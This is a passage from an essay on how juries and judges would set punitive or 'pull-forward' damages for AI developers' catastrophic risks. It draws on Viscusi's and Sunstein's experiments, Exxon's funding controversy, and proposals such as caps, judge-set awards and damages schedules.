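The judges' verdicts changed less, but their estimates of the accident's probability still nearly doubled. The judges had signed up for a programme in law and economics, so they may not have been typical. Lifting a safety order is also a different decision from punishing a company, which could explain part of the gap in both groups. Feigenson thinks differences in the information each group received may also have distorted the results. He still expects hindsight bias to affect punitive damages, because other research has found the bias so often.

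In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, Viscusi reports that almost 500 jury-eligible people made their largest errors in cases involving tiny risks of huge losses, and that state judges made fewer errors. One experiment concerned an airline that hadn't repaired a defect because the repair cost more than the expected loss from accidents. The researchers varied the number of deaths and the chance of a crash but kept the expected loss the same. Participants gave too little weight to the lower probabilities, and 84 per cent awarded punitive damages. Some judges also favoured punitive damages when the chance of a crash was one in a million but 290 people might die. Feigenson considers those judges' view defensible because the airline had saved only about $500 more than the expected loss.

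The experiment closest to pull-forward damages involved a defendant that had caused $10 million in losses but had a 90 per cent chance of causing up to $100 million. Many participants based their awards on the worst case, which was close to the expected loss of at most $91 million because the chance was so high. But a jury that did the same with a one-in-a-million risk of extinction would award $80 quadrillion instead of $80 billion. Viscusi treated damages for anything beyond the actual loss as a mistake, because a court could have collected the $100 million if that loss had occurred. A court couldn't collect damages for uninsurable harm after it occurred, so judges who were good at ignoring what might have happened would have to learn to take it into account.

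Giving probabilities too little weight can make awards too low or too high, and there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out. In the earlier example, where q was 0.2, a jury that ignored q, as the Phoenix participants ignored the chance of compensation, would award $80 billion instead of $400 billion. A jury that treated a one-in-a-million risk as one in a thousand would award 1,000 times too much.

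Jurors may also punish a developer for estimating the risk at all. In another of Viscusi's experiments, a car company knew that an electrical defect killed ten people a year. The median award was ten times higher if the company had compared the cost of a repair with the lives it would save. The geometric mean was only 1.5 times higher, and that difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. An AI developer that calculated N and then released the system anyway would create similar evidence against itself.

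### The critics and Exxon's money

Exxon was appealing the punitive award for the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill while these researchers were working. It paid for the Phoenix experiment and the study of 899 people, and helped pay for the railway study. The researchers disclosed this and said Exxon bore no responsibility for their conclusions. According to Multinational Monitor (1999), Viscusi would not say how much he had received. *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform* (Vidmar, 2004) reports that Exxon then cited the research in its litigation.

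In *Exxon v. Baker*, the Supreme Court declined to rely on the research because of this funding and instead used the median ratio of punitive damages to compensation in real verdicts. *Punitive Damages by Numbers*, an article co-written by Viscusi, replies that there is no sound scientific basis for using this median as an upper limit.

Exxon had an interest in evidence that juries are unreliable. This is a reason to examine the studies closely, but it doesn't show that their results are wrong. Exxon did not fund the survey of Chicago students, which also found strong opposition to the formula.

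Vidmar's more substantial criticism is that the experiments left out much of what happens at a trial. Participants read or watched brief summaries that favoured the plaintiff and heard no defence arguments or lower proposals for damages. The studies also didn't account for judges' power to reduce an award afterwards. Vidmar was one of 21 scholars who told the Supreme Court in *State Farm v. Campbell* that the research didn't justify its broad policy claims.

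He also points to real verdicts. Florida's state courts made only about 23 punitive awards a year between 1989 and 1998. More than a fifth were modest awards against impaired drivers, and about 7 per cent were in product liability cases. *Empirical Analysis of Juries in Tort Cases* concludes that juries usually evaluate conflicting evidence sensibly, though the legal system puts unnecessary limits on them. Theodore Eisenberg and colleagues found that, on a logarithmic scale, the features of a case predict real awards fairly well. Sunstein and colleagues accept this but reply that defendants pay in dollars, and a small error on a logarithmic scale can be a large sum.

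These verdicts are good evidence against the claim that juries are out of control, since an award close to the compensation is moderate. They are less helpful to Weil, because pull-forward damages may need to be 200 times the compensation in one case and almost nothing in another.

### When errors don't average out

Weil, like Polinsky and Shavell, thinks that juries' errors do little harm if awards are right on average. Sunstein and colleagues accept that unpredictable awards need not be inefficient if companies can calculate the average, but add that cautious managers may overreact to the chance of a very large award.

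But the experiments found bias as well as noise. Hindsight and group discussion both raised awards, while jurors who ignored a low chance of compensation awarded too little. Awards that are right on average can also fail to deter. Suppose juries award an average of $80 billion whether a system's N is $40 billion or $120 billion. The awards are unbiased across both kinds of system, but the developer of the more dangerous one gains nothing by making it safer.

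In a 1996 article, Kaplow and Shavell showed that accurate damages are valuable when injurers know, or could find out, how the harm they will do differs from the average. If injurers can't know this when they choose their precautions, charging everybody the average harm works as well as measuring each case. Weil thinks developers know more about their systems than anyone else does, so on his own account accuracy should matter a good deal.

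A limit on what the developer can pay creates another problem, even if juries' errors are unbiased. Suppose a near-miss suit is certain to succeed and the correct award is $80 billion. As before, the developer can pay at most $131 billion. The average award is $80 billion in every row below.

| How juries' awards vary | Average award | Average payment |
|---|---|---|
| All award $80 billion | $80 billion | $80 billion |
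| Half award $40 billion and half $120 billion | $80 billion | $80 billion |
| Half award $10 billion and half $150 billion | $80 billion | $70.5 billion |
| 90% award $8 billion and 10% award $728 billion | $80 billion | $20.3 billion |
| 99% award $1 billion and 1% award $7.9 trillion | $80 billion | $2.3 billion |

The developer keeps the full benefit of every award that is too low, but pays only part of the highest ones. In the fourth row, if the developer halves the risk of catastrophe and every jury halves its award, the average payment falls from $20.3 billion to $16.7 billion. The developer saves $3.6 billion when it should save $40 billion.

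Punitive awards are likely to resemble the lower rows more than the upper ones. According to figures that the law professor David Luban gave Multinational Monitor, the median punitive award was about $50,000, but a few very large awards raised the mean to $735,000. Experts' estimates of extinction risk vary even more widely. Constitutional limits would have the same effect as the limit on what the developer can pay, since appeal courts would cut the highest awards without raising the lowest. Cautious managers might take more care than the average payment alone would lead them to take, but nobody knows whether this would make up the difference.

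### Who should set the amount

One remedy is to let the jury decide whether the developer is liable and have the judge set the amount. Kansas does this for punitive damages, although Ohio's highest court struck down a similar law in 1994 for violating the right to a jury trial. A judge could state the values of N and q used to calculate an award, and an appeals court could check them, whereas a jury usually announces only a total.

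The evidence on whether judges would choose better figures than jurors is mixed. Judges did better on hindsight and small risks, but Jennifer Robbennolt, in a review that Feigenson quotes, found that they are also vulnerable to hindsight and anchoring. She found no clear evidence that their damages decisions differ in kind from jurors'. When Viscusi asked both groups to put a value on preventing a death, jurors came closer to the $5 million that economists derived from wages. The jurors' average was $5.1 million, and the judges' was $3.6 million.

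Judges could appoint neutral experts. In 1996, the federal judge overseeing thousands of lawsuits about silicone breast implants appointed four scientists, who reported two years later that the evidence didn't show that the implants caused diseases of the immune system. Those scientists had many studies of women with and without implants, whereas a panel on AI catastrophe would have no comparable evidence. It could at least correct a false claim about a test or explain why two experts disagreed.

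Sunstein and colleagues suggest having jurors do what they do well, which is to rate a defendant's conduct on a limited scale or rank it against standard cases. A formula based on surveys of the public would then convert the result into dollars. This could make punishment more consistent, but it wouldn't help a court estimate the chance of extinction, which doesn't depend on how outraged jurors are.

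A legislature could also cap awards. McMichael and Viscusi (2017), in *The Punitive Damages Calculus*, found that state caps reduce the size of punitive awards but not how often courts make them. A cap would stop the most extreme awards without making the others more accurate. The court might also need to keep the cap secret from jurors, who, Feigenson notes, can treat it as a starting point and award more on average.

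Sunstein's most ambitious proposal is to replace juries' awards with a schedule that specialists write and officials administer, like the fixed payments for workplace injuries. Hanson's checklist could be the basis of a schedule for AI. A schedule would remove most of the noise, but each category would have to be narrow enough to reward developers for making systems safer. Suppose one category covers systems whose N is from $8 billion to $80 billion, and the charge for each is $44 billion. A developer that reduced N from $80 billion to $8 billion would save nothing. Narrower categories would give developers more reason to reduce N, but would also lead to more disputes about which category each system belonged in.

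Feigenson doubts that a schedule for punitive damages would win broad support. Workers' compensation succeeded politically because it limited what employers owed and made payment more certain for injured workers. Sunstein's schedule would limit what defendants pay without offering victims much in return. An AI statute could offer victims strict liability for their own injuries and use the schedule to set the developer's charge for catastrophic risk. The government would then estimate that risk in advance, as it would under Trout's fee, but would collect nothing until someone was hurt.
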